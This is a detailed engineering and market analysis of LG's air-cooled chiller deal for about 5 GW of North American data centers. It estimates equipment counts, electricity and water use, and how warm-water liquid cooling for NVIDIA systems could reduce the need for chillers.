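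Antifreeze is a larger nuisance. Water in an outdoor coil can freeze and burst the tubes, and the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Energy saving initiatives for cooling in data centres* lists freezing among the drawbacks of such systems. Operators usually add glycol, which makes the water thicker and slightly worse at carrying heat. Mitsubishi Electric offers a special version of its chiller for sites that don't allow ethylene glycol in the building's water. One common solution is to confine the glycol to a small separate loop, which needs another pump and heat exchanger. The second exchanger adds a temperature gap. If that gap is 3°C on top of the coil's 8°C, the threshold for 20°C water drops from 12°C to 9°C.

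R-513A won't freeze in the weather at any data center. But LG's evaporator is also outdoors and contains water, so the operator has to protect it when the pumps stop in freezing weather. The controls must also keep very cold refrigerant from freezing the water inside the evaporator.

Refrigerant free cooling also has a temperature penalty, because heat passes from the water to the refrigerant and then from the refrigerant to the air, and each step needs a temperature difference. With differences of 3°C at the evaporator and 8°C at the condenser, the outdoor air threshold for 20°C water is again 9°C. A chiller with a waterside coil, which sends the building's own water outdoors, needs only one temperature difference, so it could stop its compressor in warmer weather than LG's machine. LG can reduce its temperature differences with larger heat exchangers, but competitors can do the same.

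Mild weather is the other weak point. In a single evaporator, the refrigerant boils at one temperature, which has to be lower than the temperature of the outgoing water. At 17°C outdoors, a thermosiphon with these gaps can't make 20°C water, and it can't partly cool the water either unless the chiller has a second circuit to finish the cooling. The compressor can make up for some of this by running slowly, because the small lift allows a high COP.

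LG's machine may have such a mixed mode. Ko and Evertiq say that outdoor air reduces the compressor's cooling load, which suggests that the compressor can run at reduced load as well as stop completely. Digitalisation World's *Cooling without the cost* advises buyers to demand proof of a mixed mode from any free-cooling chiller, and to count the energy used by fans and pumps over a full year.

### Is the 30% saving credible?

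LG claims that refrigerant free cooling uses about 30% less energy a year than waterside free cooling. Ko and 권 both reported that the figure comes from the company's own simulations.

Some versions of the claim are broader. 서울신문's *LG전자, AI 데이터센터용 ‘터보 칠러’ 출시* (2026) summarized it as a further cut of about 30% in annual electricity use, and IT之家 applied the 30% to the whole data center. The whole-site version is almost certainly wrong, because at a PUE of 1.25, everything other than the computing equipment uses 20% of a site's electricity. Even a cooling system that used no power couldn't save 30%. The claim makes sense only for the cooling equipment's energy use, and perhaps only for the chiller's.

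The accounts of the simulation omit the climate, the cooling load, the water temperature and any description of the waterside system that LG chose for comparison. A modern design with a large coil and no separate glycol loop would be much harder to beat than an old one with small coils and an extra heat exchanger.

In an invented example that shows how much these conditions matter, two chillers each remove 1 MW of heat and can stop their compressors at the same outdoor temperature. Each machine's compressors draw an average of 120 kW when running. The fans draw 20 kW in the refrigerant machine and 28 kW in the waterside machine because of its second coil, which also adds 4 kW of pumping during free cooling.

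| Share of the year with compressor off | Waterside, average power | Refrigerant, average power | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 125 kW | 116 kW | 7% |
| 50% | 90 kW | 80 kW | 11% |
| 90% | 44 kW | 32 kW | 27% |

The percentage nearly quadruples from the top row to the bottom, but the power saved rises only from about 9 kW to about 12 kW. The percentage rises mostly because total power use falls, since neither machine uses much power when its compressor is off nearly all year.

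On these numbers, achieving LG's 30% figure would take a cold climate, warm water or both. In the middle row, the refrigerant machine could reach 30% only by keeping its compressor off for about 64% of the year instead of 50%, which is about 1,200 more hours. That is possible if LG compared its chiller with a waterside system that had a wide approach temperature. It seems unlikely if LG compared it with a good waterside system, which would also get partial free cooling in mild weather.

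Different assumptions would change the results. If the second coil doubled the fan power, the saving would be larger in every row. Running spare chillers would shrink the gap between the two designs in kilowatts, because spreading the load over more machines lets each fan turn more slowly. Fan power falls roughly with the cube of speed, so a fan at 80% speed uses about half its full power.

Danfoss gives a similar figure from a working data center, but for a different technology. It says the low-lift chiller design in the NEXTDC trial "can save more than 30% in energy costs". The trial involved one chiller, and Danfoss sells the compressors. The claim concerns a compressor running at low lift in cool weather, and does not compare refrigerant free cooling with waterside free cooling. It supports the idea that reducing lift saves a lot of electricity, which the COP formula already implies,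 but adds little support for LG's figure.

Refrigerant free cooling probably does save energy at many sites, since it removes the air resistance of one coil and some pumping. But 30% looks high as a typical saving across the United States and Canada. Sites in Quebec or Minnesota have the best chance of reaching it. In Texas or Arizona, with water at 20°C, the compressor would run for most of the year with either kind of free cooling, and its efficiency in hot weather would affect the electricity bill more than the choice between them.

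## How much equipment, electricity and water does cooling 5 GW take?

LG and AIR have not said how many chillers the agreement covers, but the 5 GW figure allows a rough estimate. If the computing equipment alone draws 5 GW, cooling it would take about 2,500 chillers with 2 MW of cooling capacity each, or 3,000 with spares. The chillers would draw around 1 GW of electricity on a hot day and perhaps half that on average over a year. They would use almost no water on site. These estimates all depend on assumptions, and the electricity estimate could easily be off by half.

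### Counting the machines

American engineers measure a chiller's capacity in refrigeration tons. One ton is the cooling that a short ton (907 kg) of ice provides as it melts over 24 hours, or 3.517 kW of heat removed.

If the 5 GW is the power of the computing equipment alone (Case A), the chillers have to remove about 5 GW of heat, or 1.42 million tons of cooling, because nearly all of the power becomes heat. If the 5 GW is the total power of the sites (Case B), a PUE of 1.25 leaves 4 GW for computing, which needs 1.14 million tons.

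In the industry, "power capacity" can mean either the computing load that a building can serve or the grid connection that its developer has requested, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026). Ko's phrase for the LG projects, "combined capacity", could mean either. If it means grid connections, even 4 GW may be too high an estimate of the computing load, because developers add a margin to their requests.

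LG has not published the cooling capacity of the model it will supply, so 2 MW per machine is a guess. It falls between the maximum capacities of two comparable products. Mitsubishi Electric's chiller reaches 1,558 kW, and Trane's *High-Performance Chillers for High-Density Data Centers* (2025) lists an air-cooled model with magnetic bearings that reaches 850 tons, or 3 MW.

| Size of each chiller | Case A | Case A with 20% spare | Case B | Case B with 20% spare |
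|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 MW | 3,333 | 4,000 | 2,667 | 3,200 |
| 2 MW | 2,500 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| 3 MW | 1,667 | 2,000 | 1,333 | 1,600 |

With 20% spare, a site that needs five chillers installs six. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) uses the same margin and calculates that 100 MW of computing needs about 34,000 tons of chiller capacity. For 5 GW, that is 1.7 million tons, or about 3,000 chillers of 2 MW each. The paper also lists a 10% allowance for losses in the data hall's power equipment, which gives off heat too. But the 20% margin alone produces the 34,000 tons, so the total doesn't seem to include the losses. Including them would raise the count to about 3,300 chillers.

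A chiller's capacity also depends on water and air temperatures. With warmer water, the refrigerant evaporates at a higher pressure and its vapor is denser, so the compressor can usually move more heat. Hot outdoor air reduces capacity, and chillers in long rows heat the air around one another. Trane advertises one chiller for hot rooftops as reliable in air of up to 145°F (63°C), which is hotter than any weather on record.

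### The electricity bill

At a COP of 5, the chillers in Case A draw 1 GW on a hot day. They draw much less in cool weather, when the compressors slow down or stop. If the COP averages 10 over the year, the chillers draw 0.5 GW on average, which adds up to about 4.4 terawatt-hours (TWh), roughly what 400,000 American homes use in a year. In Case B, the power and energy figures are a fifth lower.

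A COP of 5 may be too high for hot weather. The example chiller in the account of the COP formula used 260 kW, including its fans and controls, to remove 1 MW of heat at 35°C, a COP of 3.8. Similar chillers would need 1.3 GW of electricity to remove 5 GW of heat on a day that hot.

The yearly figure depends heavily on climate. The table below is based on the refrigerant free-cooling machine from the earlier comparison, which draws an average of 140 kW per megawatt of heat with its compressor on and 20 kW with it off.

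| Share of the year with compressor off | Average COP | Average power for 5 GW of heat | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6 | 0.58 GW | 5.1 TWh |
| 33% | 10 | 0.50 GW | 4.4 TWh |
| 50% | 12.5 | 0.40 GW | 3.5 TWh |
| 90% | 31 | 0.16 GW | 1.4 TWh |

The difference between climates is probably larger than the table shows, because the table uses the same figure for a running compressor in Arizona and in Quebec, although the one in Arizona draws more power.

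Load matters about as much. The 4.4 TWh for Case A is based on every server running at full power all year, which no data center achieves. Smith and colleagues estimate that average use of grid connections is around 50%, though they warn that the evidence is thin. If the sites in Case B drew half of their 5 GW on average, about 2 GW of computing would be running, and the chillers would use 1.8 TWh a year at a COP of 10, or 40% of the Case A figure.

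Operators can also save electricity by using warmer cooling water. In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) simulated liquid-cooled data centers in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. One of their two designs releases heat through dry outdoor coils and runs a chiller when the weather is too warm for the coils alone. In that design, raising the temperature of the water supplied to the racks from 20°C to 35°C cut cooling energy by 21% to 59%. Warm places saved the most because cool ones already didn't need the chiller for much of the year.

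Warmer water makes the servers use more electricity, though, because hotter transistors leak more current. When Zhang and colleagues included measured data on how GPU power rises with temperature, total electricity use in their evaporative design was lowest with water at 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco. Above those temperatures, the servers' extra electricity use exceeded the cooling system's savings. An operator tracking only PUE would miss this, because the wasted power counts as computing and so improves the ratio.

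### Does the estimate fit measured PUE?

In Case A, chillers that draw 0.5 GW on average add 0.10 to PUE. Pumps, indoor fans, lighting and losses in power equipment add more, so the estimate is believable only if real sites have a PUE well above 1.10.

*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.52 from 644 responses, down from 1.54 in 2025. That average gives a small, old server room the same weight as a huge new campus. When larger sites count for more, the average falls to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). The trade site Data Center Post gives 2025 averages of 1.38 for data center providers and about 1.21 for hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that LG's chillers are supposed to serve.

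| Group | PUE | Electricity beyond computing, for 5 GW of computing |
|---|---|---|
| All surveyed sites, 2026 | 1.52 | 2.6 GW |
| Data center providers, 2025 | 1.38 | 1.9 GW |
| Surveyed sites weighted by capacity, 2026 | 1.36 | 1.8 GW |
| Hyperscalers, 2025 | 1.21 | 1.05 GW |

Even at the hyperscalers' PUE of 1.21, the chillers' 0.5 GW would leave a plausible 0.55 GW for all other overhead. But this comparison can't confirm the COP of 10. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the best results at new sites partly to outdoor air and evaporative cooling, so a site that relies on air-cooled chillers may well have a higher PUE. Operators also measure PUE at different points. Masanet explains that some meter the "computing" electricity before it passes through all of the site's power equipment, which counts later losses as computing and lowers the ratio.

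### Saving electricity by evaporating water

The main alternative to an air-cooled chiller is a water-cooled one with a cooling tower. Its refrigerant passes heat to a separate circuit of water, which the tower sprays through a stream of outdoor air. Some of the water evaporates, and each liter that evaporates removes about 0.67 kWh of heat. Evaporation can cool the remaining water below the air temperature, so the refrigerant condenses at a lower temperature and the compressor does less work.

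The electricity savings are largest in hot weather. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives the usual reduction in peak summer cooling power as 25% to 35% compared with dry cooling. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) gives a wider range of 10% to 35%, based on industry disclosures. Case A needs 1 GW on a hot day, so the saving would be 100 to 350 MW using the wider range.

A developer with a fixed grid connection could use the power saved on cooling to run more servers. Suppose that on the hottest day, each megawatt of computing needs 0.20 MW for chillers and 0.05 MW for everything else. A 5 GW connection then supports 4.0 GW of computing. If cooling towers cut the cooling power by 30%, the same connection supports 4.2 GW. Where the grid can't supply more power, the extra 200 MW of servers could be worth far more to the developer than the electricity saved over the year.

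The towers need a lot of water in return. The usual measure is water usage effectiveness (WUE), the liters of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing electricity. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, liquid-cooled sites with evaporative towers used 0.38 to 2.63 liters, with a median of 1.21. At full load, 5 GW of computing uses 43.8 TWh a year, so the towers would consume 17 to 115 billion liters a year, or 53 billion at the median. Sites in hot, dry places are at the top of the range.

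Water use also depends on how operators run the towers. Zhang and colleagues calculated the median of 1.21 by assuming that the sprays run whenever the outdoor air is above 1°C. When they assumed that the sprays stay off until the air reaches 20°C, the median fell by 70%.

An air-cooled chiller evaporates no water, but its pipes have to be filled. Masanet estimates that this takes 468,000 to 1.5 million liters for a 100 MW data center, which scales to 23 to 75 million liters for 5 GW. The pipes are filled once, apart from occasional flushing and refilling. Staff and humidifiers also use some water with any type of chiller.

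Figures from real sites are incomplete. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white paper summary posted on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, reports that seven of the 20 largest operators publish no WUE. Some of the others report the water they withdraw and some report only the water they consume, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Amazon Web Services, which funded the work, had the lowest WUE.

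The phrase "closed loop" can also mislead, because it may refer only to the loop inside the building. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* describes a data center under construction whose owner says its liquid cooling "recirculates the same water". The site still needs up to 8 million gallons (30 million liters) a day on the hottest days, because it uses evaporation to help release the heat outdoors.

### Does the water use just move to power plants?

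Many power plants evaporate water to cool their steam, so a chiller that uses more electricity can also increase water use at the power plant. The extra electricity an air-cooled chiller needs could in principle use as much water there as the chiller saves at the data center.

Alston, Love and Haider (2026), in *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, tested this with a model of Michigan's grid. They added a hypothetical data center with 200 MW of computing and calculated hour by hour which power plants would raise their output to supply it. Then they compared types of cooling.

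| Annual result for 200 MW of computing | Water-cooled chiller | Air-cooled chiller | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site electricity | 3.08 TWh | 4.06 TWh | +32% |
| Water consumed on site | 6.45 billion liters | 0.21 billion liters | −97% |
| Water consumed at power plants | 4.48 billion liters | 5.91 billion liters | +32% |
| Total water | 10.93 billion liters | 6.12 billion liters | −44% |

The air-cooled site used much less water overall, even though the power plants supplying it used more. But the 32% rise in electricity is too high for a modern AI site, because Alston and colleagues deliberately used worst-case figures for midsize data centers. Their results imply a PUE of about 1.8 with the water-cooled chiller and 2.3 with the air-cooled one, while the survey average is 1.52 even with old server rooms included. They also used a high WUE for the water-cooled site, about 3.7 liters per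 kWh, so the study overstates the water savings as well as the extra electricity.

If towers used 30% less cooling electricity all year, cooling 5 GW would take an estimated 3.1 TWh a year instead of 4.4 TWh. That assumption is generous, since the published savings are for summer peaks. In the model, Michigan's power plants consumed about 1.46 liters of water for each extra kilowatt-hour. At that rate, saving 1.3 TWh would cut power plants' water consumption by 1.9 billion liters, while the towers would consume 53 billion liters.

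Air-cooled chillers would therefore cut the water consumed for cooling by almost 90%. Generating electricity for the servers consumes another 64 billion liters with either design. Including that water reduces the cut to 42%, close to what Alston and colleagues found.

The towers would save water overall only if power plants consumed more than 40 liters per kilowatt-hour. According to Masanet, published figures for common kinds of generation other than hydropower are below 5 liters. Hydropower's figure can be far higher because water evaporates from reservoirs, but it depends mostly on how analysts count that evaporation. One source gives 84 liters per kilowatt-hour for the United States if all the evaporation is attributed to hydropower. It gives 4.32 liters after subtracting the evaporation that would have happened without the dam and dividing the rest among all the reservoir's uses.

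Alston and colleagues set hydropower's water consumption at zero because running the turbines harder barely changes how much water evaporates from the reservoir. That method is better for a new data center, which adds load to existing dams. The choice matters most in places such as Quebec, where AIR has a local company and dams generate nearly all the electricity. The towers would look better there only if the 84-liter figure were used.

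The location of the water use can matter more than the total. Alston and colleagues also modeled three data centers proposed in Michigan, assuming water-cooled chillers with free cooling. Their combined demand was 4,625 MW, close to the size of LG's agreement. In the model, the sites consumed 71 billion liters of water a year directly, and the power plants supplying them consumed another 53 billion. In one river subbasin, the share of the available water that people consume rose by 6.7 percentage points, almost entirely because of the data centers' own cooling. When the researchers moved the sites elsewhere in the state, the largest increase in any subbasin fell to 2.8 points.

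Air-cooled chillers would remove most of that local demand but leave the part spread among power plants, which can still do harm. In the model, the consumption share in one Michigan subbasin with no data center rose by about 1.5 percentage points, entirely because of power generation, from a baseline already higher than its neighbors'. The model reduces the state's grid to four regions, so it only approximates which plants respond.

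Owners can use different cooling methods at different times of year. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* describes a 24-month trial in which the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) added a thermosiphon cooler to a data center that used evaporative cooling. The WUE fell from 1.27 to 0.70 with no loss of energy performance. LG's chiller probably also works as a thermosiphon in cold weather, but on hot days it has to run its compressor, whereas the NREL system could evaporate water.

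Dry cooling doesn't always use more electricity, either. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, it had a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and water temperature. The evaporative towers' spray pumps ran almost constantly, while the fans on the dry coils could slow down and use very little power. But the simulations covered water temperatures from 20°C to 50°C, and dry cooling did best with warm water, when the chiller seldom had to run. With water near 20°C, evaporative cooling generally had the lower PUE. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), a simulation study of Tampa, Florida, likewise gives a lower COP for its air-cooled chiller than for its water-cooled one.

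At most of the sites AIR is likely to serve, LG's chillers would save a great deal of water but use some extra electricity, mainly on the hottest afternoons. That is a good tradeoff in Arizona if the grid can carry the extra load, but a less attractive one beside a large river in a region short of power.

### How big is 5 GW?

LG compares the contract with a single year of growth in the world's data centers, which is a poor comparison because the contract may run for many years. The Omdia forecast behind the comparison, which 류 reported, is also surprisingly high, at 108 GW of new capacity in 2027, a rise of 48% in one year.

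Smith and colleagues project that grid connections for US data centers will grow by 22% a year, from about 44 GW in 2024 to 148 GW in 2030, an average increase of 17.4 GW a year. The United States has more data centers than any other country, so at that pace the world seems unlikely to add 108 GW in one year. Omdia may be counting a different kind of capacity or expecting a much faster build-out.

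The US projection is the more useful comparison for LG, since most of AIR's offices are there.

| If the 5 GW is spread over | Average per year | Share of Omdia's world growth in 2027 | Share of projected average US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 GW | 4.6% | 29% |
| 3 years | 1.7 GW | 1.5% | 10% |
| 5 years | 1 GW | 0.9% | 6% |
| 10 years | 0.5 GW | 0.5% | 3% |

The last column slightly overstates LG's share because some of the projects are in Canada. However, it may understate the share if the 5 GW refers to computing power, because the US projection is based on grid connections, which are larger than the computing power they supply. Over five years, Case A with spares would require about 600 chillers a year, each with a capacity of 2 MW.

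## Will liquid-cooled AI servers still need chillers?

The estimate of 2,500 chillers for 5 GW of computing assumes that chillers remove all the heat. Direct-to-chip liquid cooling weakens that assumption because it can use water warm enough for outdoor air alone to cool for most of the year. Most large AI data centers will probably still have chillers, and even NVIDIA's reference design includes them. But sites that use the warmest water NVIDIA allows could need fewer than half as many, and sites in cool places could need very few.

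Air carries heat poorly, so it has to be far cooler than the processors it cools. In Trane's *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1GW AI Factory*, a reference design for sites full of NVIDIA racks, the air handlers need 22°C water to supply 27°C air. Liquid in a cold plate absorbs the same heat across a much smaller temperature difference, so it can arrive much warmer without overheating the chip.

### Huang's remark

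On January 5, 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the company's next AI system, Vera Rubin, at the CES trade show in Las Vegas. Huang said it used twice the power of its predecessor, Grace Blackwell, but took in cooling water at the same 45°C. "With 45 degrees C, no water chillers are necessary for data centers," he added, as quoted in Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia*.

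Shares in cooling companies fell the next day. During trading, Johnson Controls was down 7.5% and Trane Technologies 5.3%, while Carrier lost only 1.1% (Chauhan, *Data center cooling-related stocks drop after Nvidia CEO Huang's comments*, 2026). By the close, Johnson Controls was down 6.2% and Trane 2.5%, according to Bloomberg's *Data-Center Cooling Stocks Sink After Nvidia CEO's CES Talk* (2026). Modine, a smaller maker of cooling equipment, fell as much as 21% before closing down 7.5%.

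Analysts at Barclays called Huang's comments "rather dramatic at first glance" but advised investors not to take them lightly. They estimated that data centers accounted for about 10% of Trane's sales and 5% of Carrier's. If Trane's data center business was worth as much per dollar of sales as the rest of the company, a 2.5% fall in Trane's market value equaled a quarter of that business's value.

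That fall in share prices looks large, given that the figure was not new. Huang said Grace Blackwell already accepted 45°C water, so its buyers' reasons for ordering chillers still applied. Even so, most of the shares had not fully recovered four weeks later, according to Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026).

### Where the 45°C applies

The 45°C figure is the coolant's temperature as it enters the rack (Parker, 2026, *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, NVIDIA blog). The coolant, three parts water to one part propylene glycol, leaves at about 55°C. It circulates only between the servers and the CDU, and the building's water on the other side of the CDU has to be cooler.

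Trane's CDU needs building water at 41°C to supply coolant at 45°C. An outdoor coil that cools water to within 8°C of the air temperature could therefore do all the cooling in air of up to 33°C. If the 45°C applied to the building's water instead, the limit would be 37°C.

Those 4°C matter a lot in hot places. The table gives rounded estimates for a typical year, based on each region's usual summer temperatures rather than counts from one weather station.

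| Region | Hours a year above 33°C | Hours a year above 37°C |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | about 75 | fewer than 10 |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | about 600 | about 100 |
| Phoenix | about 2,000 | about 1,000 |

An unusually hot summer could easily double the smaller numbers. A large site will also pass its limit more often than you would expect from the weather alone, because rows of equipment heat the air around one another.

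For Northern Virginia, the estimate agrees with NVIDIA's more careful version of the claim. Parker quotes Ali Heydari, the company's director of data center cooling, as saying that its design might need chillers for "maybe 1% of the year", or about 88 hours, in some climates. Parker also writes that chillers in warmer climates may run "just a few days a year", which is too optimistic for Phoenix, which Parker names as a hard case. Two thousand hours is almost a quarter of the year, spread over most days from late spring to early fall.

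### Trim cooling

An operator that exceeds the limit for only 75 hours a year still has to cool the servers during those hours. Operators usually do this with trim cooling, in which the outdoor coil removes as much heat as it can and a chiller removes the rest.

The chiller capacity a site needs depends on the hottest hour in which it must keep running, not on the number of hot hours. With a 4°C gap in the CDU, the building's water returns at about 51°C and must be cooled to 41°C before it goes back in. At steady flow, the heat an outdoor coil removes is proportional to the difference between the temperatures of the returning water and the air. When it is 33°C outdoors, that difference is 18°C and the coil removes all the heat. At 40°C, the difference is only 11°C, so the coil removes 11/18 of the heat and the chiller must remove the rest.

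| Outdoor air | Heat removed by the outdoor coil | Heat left for the chiller |
|---|---|---|
| 33°C | 100% | 0% |
| 37°C | 78% | 22% |
| 40°C | 61% | 39% |
| 45°C | 33% | 67% |

Trane's design allows for a maximum of 40°C in Albuquerque, New Mexico. A site there with 45°C coolant would need chillers for more than a third of its liquid-cooled load, even if most of them sat idle for most of the year. This benefits companies that sell chillers, since they earn their money from selling the machines, however many hours the machines run.

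Warmer water also lowers the operator's electricity bill. Suppose the refrigerant evaporates 5°C below the outgoing water and condenses 10°C above the outdoor air, and the chiller reaches half the theoretical limit on COP. On a 40°C day, its compressor has a COP of about 4 when the chiller cools water to 20°C, and about 11 when it cools water to 41°C.

But some air-cooled chillers cannot make water that warm. Trane gives 30°C as the upper limit for its air-cooled magnetic-bearing model, and LG has not published a limit for the chiller it will supply to AIR. If LG's chiller has a similar limit, an owner could not set it to 41°C and use it for trim cooling.

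Owners also have alternatives to chillers for this job. They can buy larger coils, which raise the outdoor limit from 33°C to 36°C by reducing the approach from 8°C to 5°C. Trane describes another method, adiabatic pre-cooling, which evaporates water into the air just before the air reaches the coils. This works best in hot, dry places such as Phoenix, but water is scarce there.

The operator can instead slow the servers down. A coil's approach shrinks roughly in proportion to the heat it handles, so at 35°C outdoors the site could run at about 75% of full power without a chiller. In Northern Virginia, losing a fifth of the computing for 75 hours would reduce the year's output by less than 0.2%. That seems a small loss in exchange for leaving out hundreds of chillers, and a company training its own models might accept it. A cloud company that has promised its customers steady capacity probably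 would not, and in Phoenix the loss would be far too large for any operator.

### The heat that leaves in air

In a liquid-cooled data center, air still carries away some of the heat, and cooling that air takes colder water than the cold plates need. If the water must be 22°C and can only be cooled to within 8°C of the outdoor temperature, outdoor air can do all the cooling only when it is below 14°C. The rest of the year, the air-cooled part of the load needs a chiller, even in Northern Virginia.

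Air cooling's share of the load is small and may be shrinking. Parker describes the Rubin systems as entirely liquid-cooled, with no fans, and the liquid now cools network cards and power connections as well as processors. But storage, some network equipment and the rooms where people work still need cool air. Trane's design assigns 7% of the load to air cooling, which would be 350 MW at 5 GW of computing.

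Adding this to the trim cooling gives a rough count of chillers for 5 GW, before spares, assuming 2 MW per chiller as in the earlier estimate.

| Site design | Share of heat that needs chiller capacity | Chillers |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers sized for all the heat | 100% | 2,500 |
| 45°C coolant, outdoor air up to 40°C | 43% | about 1,080 |
| 45°C coolant, outdoor air up to 38°C | 33% | about 820 |
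| 45°C coolant, outdoor air never above 33°C | 7% | 175 |

Huang's claim is therefore nearly right for the last row, but wrong for the others unless the owner chooses sprays, larger coils or slower servers. Northern Virginia is closer to the third row than to the last, because a careful designer plans for a rare 38°C afternoon rather than a typical summer.

### Later hardware and cooler chips

A data center building can last for decades, but its owner may replace the servers every few years, and nobody knows what water temperature the servers of 2032 will tolerate.

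A processor is hotter than its coolant by roughly its power multiplied by the thermal resistance between the two. For example, a hypothetical 1 kW chip that runs 30°C hotter than its coolant would be at 75°C with 45°C coolant. A 2 kW successor with the same cold plate would run 60°C hotter than the coolant and reach 105°C, which is too hot for most processors. The maker would then have to improve the cold plate or require cooler water. NVIDIA apparently improved the cold plate for Rubin, which doubled the power while keeping the coolant at 45°C, but it may not be able to do the same for the next generation.

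An owner who leaves out chillers is assuming that NVIDIA will keep doing this and that no tenant will ever want to install air-cooled servers. Chillers protect the owner if either assumption turns out to be wrong. An owner could also reserve space and pipe connections and buy chillers later, which would cost less up front. That option is less useful while chillers take many months to arrive.

The argument that cooler water makes chips faster has weaker support. According to Parker, the processors run at full performance with coolant at 45°C because the cold plates keep them within tested limits. NVIDIA has an interest in saying so, but it also designed the chips and would have to deal with customer complaints if the claim were wrong.

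The better argument for cooler water is that it could reduce the power chips lose to leakage, which Zhang and colleagues included in their simulations. At a site with a fixed grid connection, the saved power could run more servers, raising the output of the whole site without making any single chip faster. Whether it does depends on how much electricity the chillers use to cool the water.

### What the reference designs include

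NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, based on a guide from August 2026, places chillers in two utility buildings beside the computing halls. The design is a template that engineers adapt for a particular site. Dry coolers, which are large coils with fans and no compressor, stand outside. The plant supplies warmer water to the CDUs and cooler water to the air handlers. NVIDIA describes its 45°C coolant as a way to reject heat "without full mechanical chilling", which is a much weaker claim than Huang's.

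The overview doesn't give the chillers' capacity. They could be a small plant for the air handlers, or large enough to provide extra cooling for the whole site on a hot day.

Trane's design with air-cooled chillers is closer to what LG is selling to AIR. Its racks receive coolant at 30°C rather than 45°C, and outdoor chillers with magnetic bearings cool all of the building's water. It uses 35 chillers of about 2.9 MW each for every 102.4 MW of liquid-cooled racks. Trane's similarly titled companion design, *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1 GW AI Factory* (2026), uses the same water temperatures but has water-cooled chillers and dry coolers.

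| | NVIDIA | Trane, air-cooled | Trane, water-cooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant entering the racks | up to 45°C | 30°C | 30°C |
| Building water for CDUs | not stated | 26°C | 26°C |
| Building water for air handlers | not stated | 22°C | 22°C |
| Chillers | yes | yes | yes |
| Equipment that releases heat outdoors | dry coolers | the chillers | dry coolers |

In cool weather, Trane's water-cooled plant can switch off its chillers and cool with the dry coolers alone. In milder weather the dry coolers and chillers share the load, and on hot days the chillers handle all of it. The air-cooled design has no free-cooling coil, so its compressors keep running in cold weather, but they use less power because they run at low lift. LG's refrigerant free cooling would have an advantage over this design if it can stop the compressor completely.

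Raising the water temperature by even a few degrees saves power. Trane calculated that supplying the CDUs with water at 26°C, instead of supplying the whole site at 22°C, would cut cooling power by 14% and free 35 MW for computing at a 1 GW site. If 35 MW is 14% of cooling power, cooling took about 250 MW before the change. That is a COP of about 4, close to the hot-day figure of 3.8 in the earlier electricity estimate.

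Trane makes chillers, so its designs are not neutral evidence that data centers need them. Its CDU can supply coolant at 45°C, but Trane chose 30°C. The NVIDIA design is better evidence because it includes chillers even though NVIDIA would benefit if its customers used less power for cooling and more for GPUs.

The NVIDIA design also poses a risk for LG. It uses water-cooled chillers, which stand indoors and pass their heat to dry coolers through a water circuit, while LG's agreement with AIR covers air-cooled chillers. Owners don't have to follow NVIDIA's layout, but those who do would have no obvious place for LG's air-cooled chillers.

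### How fast is liquid cooling spreading?

TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling Becomes Standard for High-End AI Infrastructure* (2026), published in August, forecasts that liquid cooling will reach 53% of AI chips in 2026, up from about 33% in 2025, and approach 60% in 2027. In November 2025, the market research firm had expected only 47% for 2026, according to Stock News' *TrendForce Forecasts Over 20% YoY Growth in Global AI Server Shipments* (2025). TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling to Scale in AI Data Centers* (2025) put the share at 14% in 2024.

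DIGITIMES's *Containerized data center and liquid cooling development* similarly puts the 2026 share of liquid cooling above 50%, though it counts AI servers rather than chips. According to TrendForce, Google uses liquid cooling in more than 80% of its AI servers, well above the average.

The share of heat that liquid carries is probably higher than the share of chips it cools, because the most powerful chips need liquid cooling. If the 53% of chips that are liquid-cooled used 1.2 kW each and the other 47% used 0.6 kW each, the liquid-cooled chips would give off 69% of the heat.

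The need for chillers depends on water temperature, which none of these figures measures. A site that follows Trane's design counts as liquid-cooled but has chillers for its entire load. If TrendForce is right, about 40% of AI chips will still be air-cooled in 2027. The spread of liquid cooling therefore sets an upper limit on the threat to chiller demand in the next year or two. The actual threat is smaller because many liquid-cooled sites will run on water well below 45°C.

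### Inside a coolant distribution unit

A liquid-cooled site needs CDUs whether a chiller or a dry cooler releases the heat outdoors.

The heat exchanger is a stack of thin steel plates with coolant on one side of each plate and building water on the other. More plate area allows a smaller temperature gap between the two liquids but takes up more space. Trane's units have a gap of 4°C. A 2 MW unit that nVent builds to an open Google specification has a gap of 3°C, according to *nVent Google Project Deschutes 5.0 CDU, CX121 liquid cooling* (2026). The smaller gap raises the outdoor temperature limit for 45°C coolant from 33°C to 34°C.

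Pumps, usually including a spare, push the coolant through the racks, and variable-speed drives adjust the flow. A filter catches particles before they reach the fine channels in the cold plates. Trane's filters stop particles of 25 microns, about a third of the width of a human hair. Sensors measure temperature, pressure and flow, and a valve lets in more building water when the coolant gets too warm.

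When thousands of GPUs start a task together, their heat output jumps, and the valve must open quickly, before the coolant warms too much. LG Electronics lists a temperature precision of ±0.25°C for its 600 kW unit but says actual results depend on site conditions. The unit also detects leaks.

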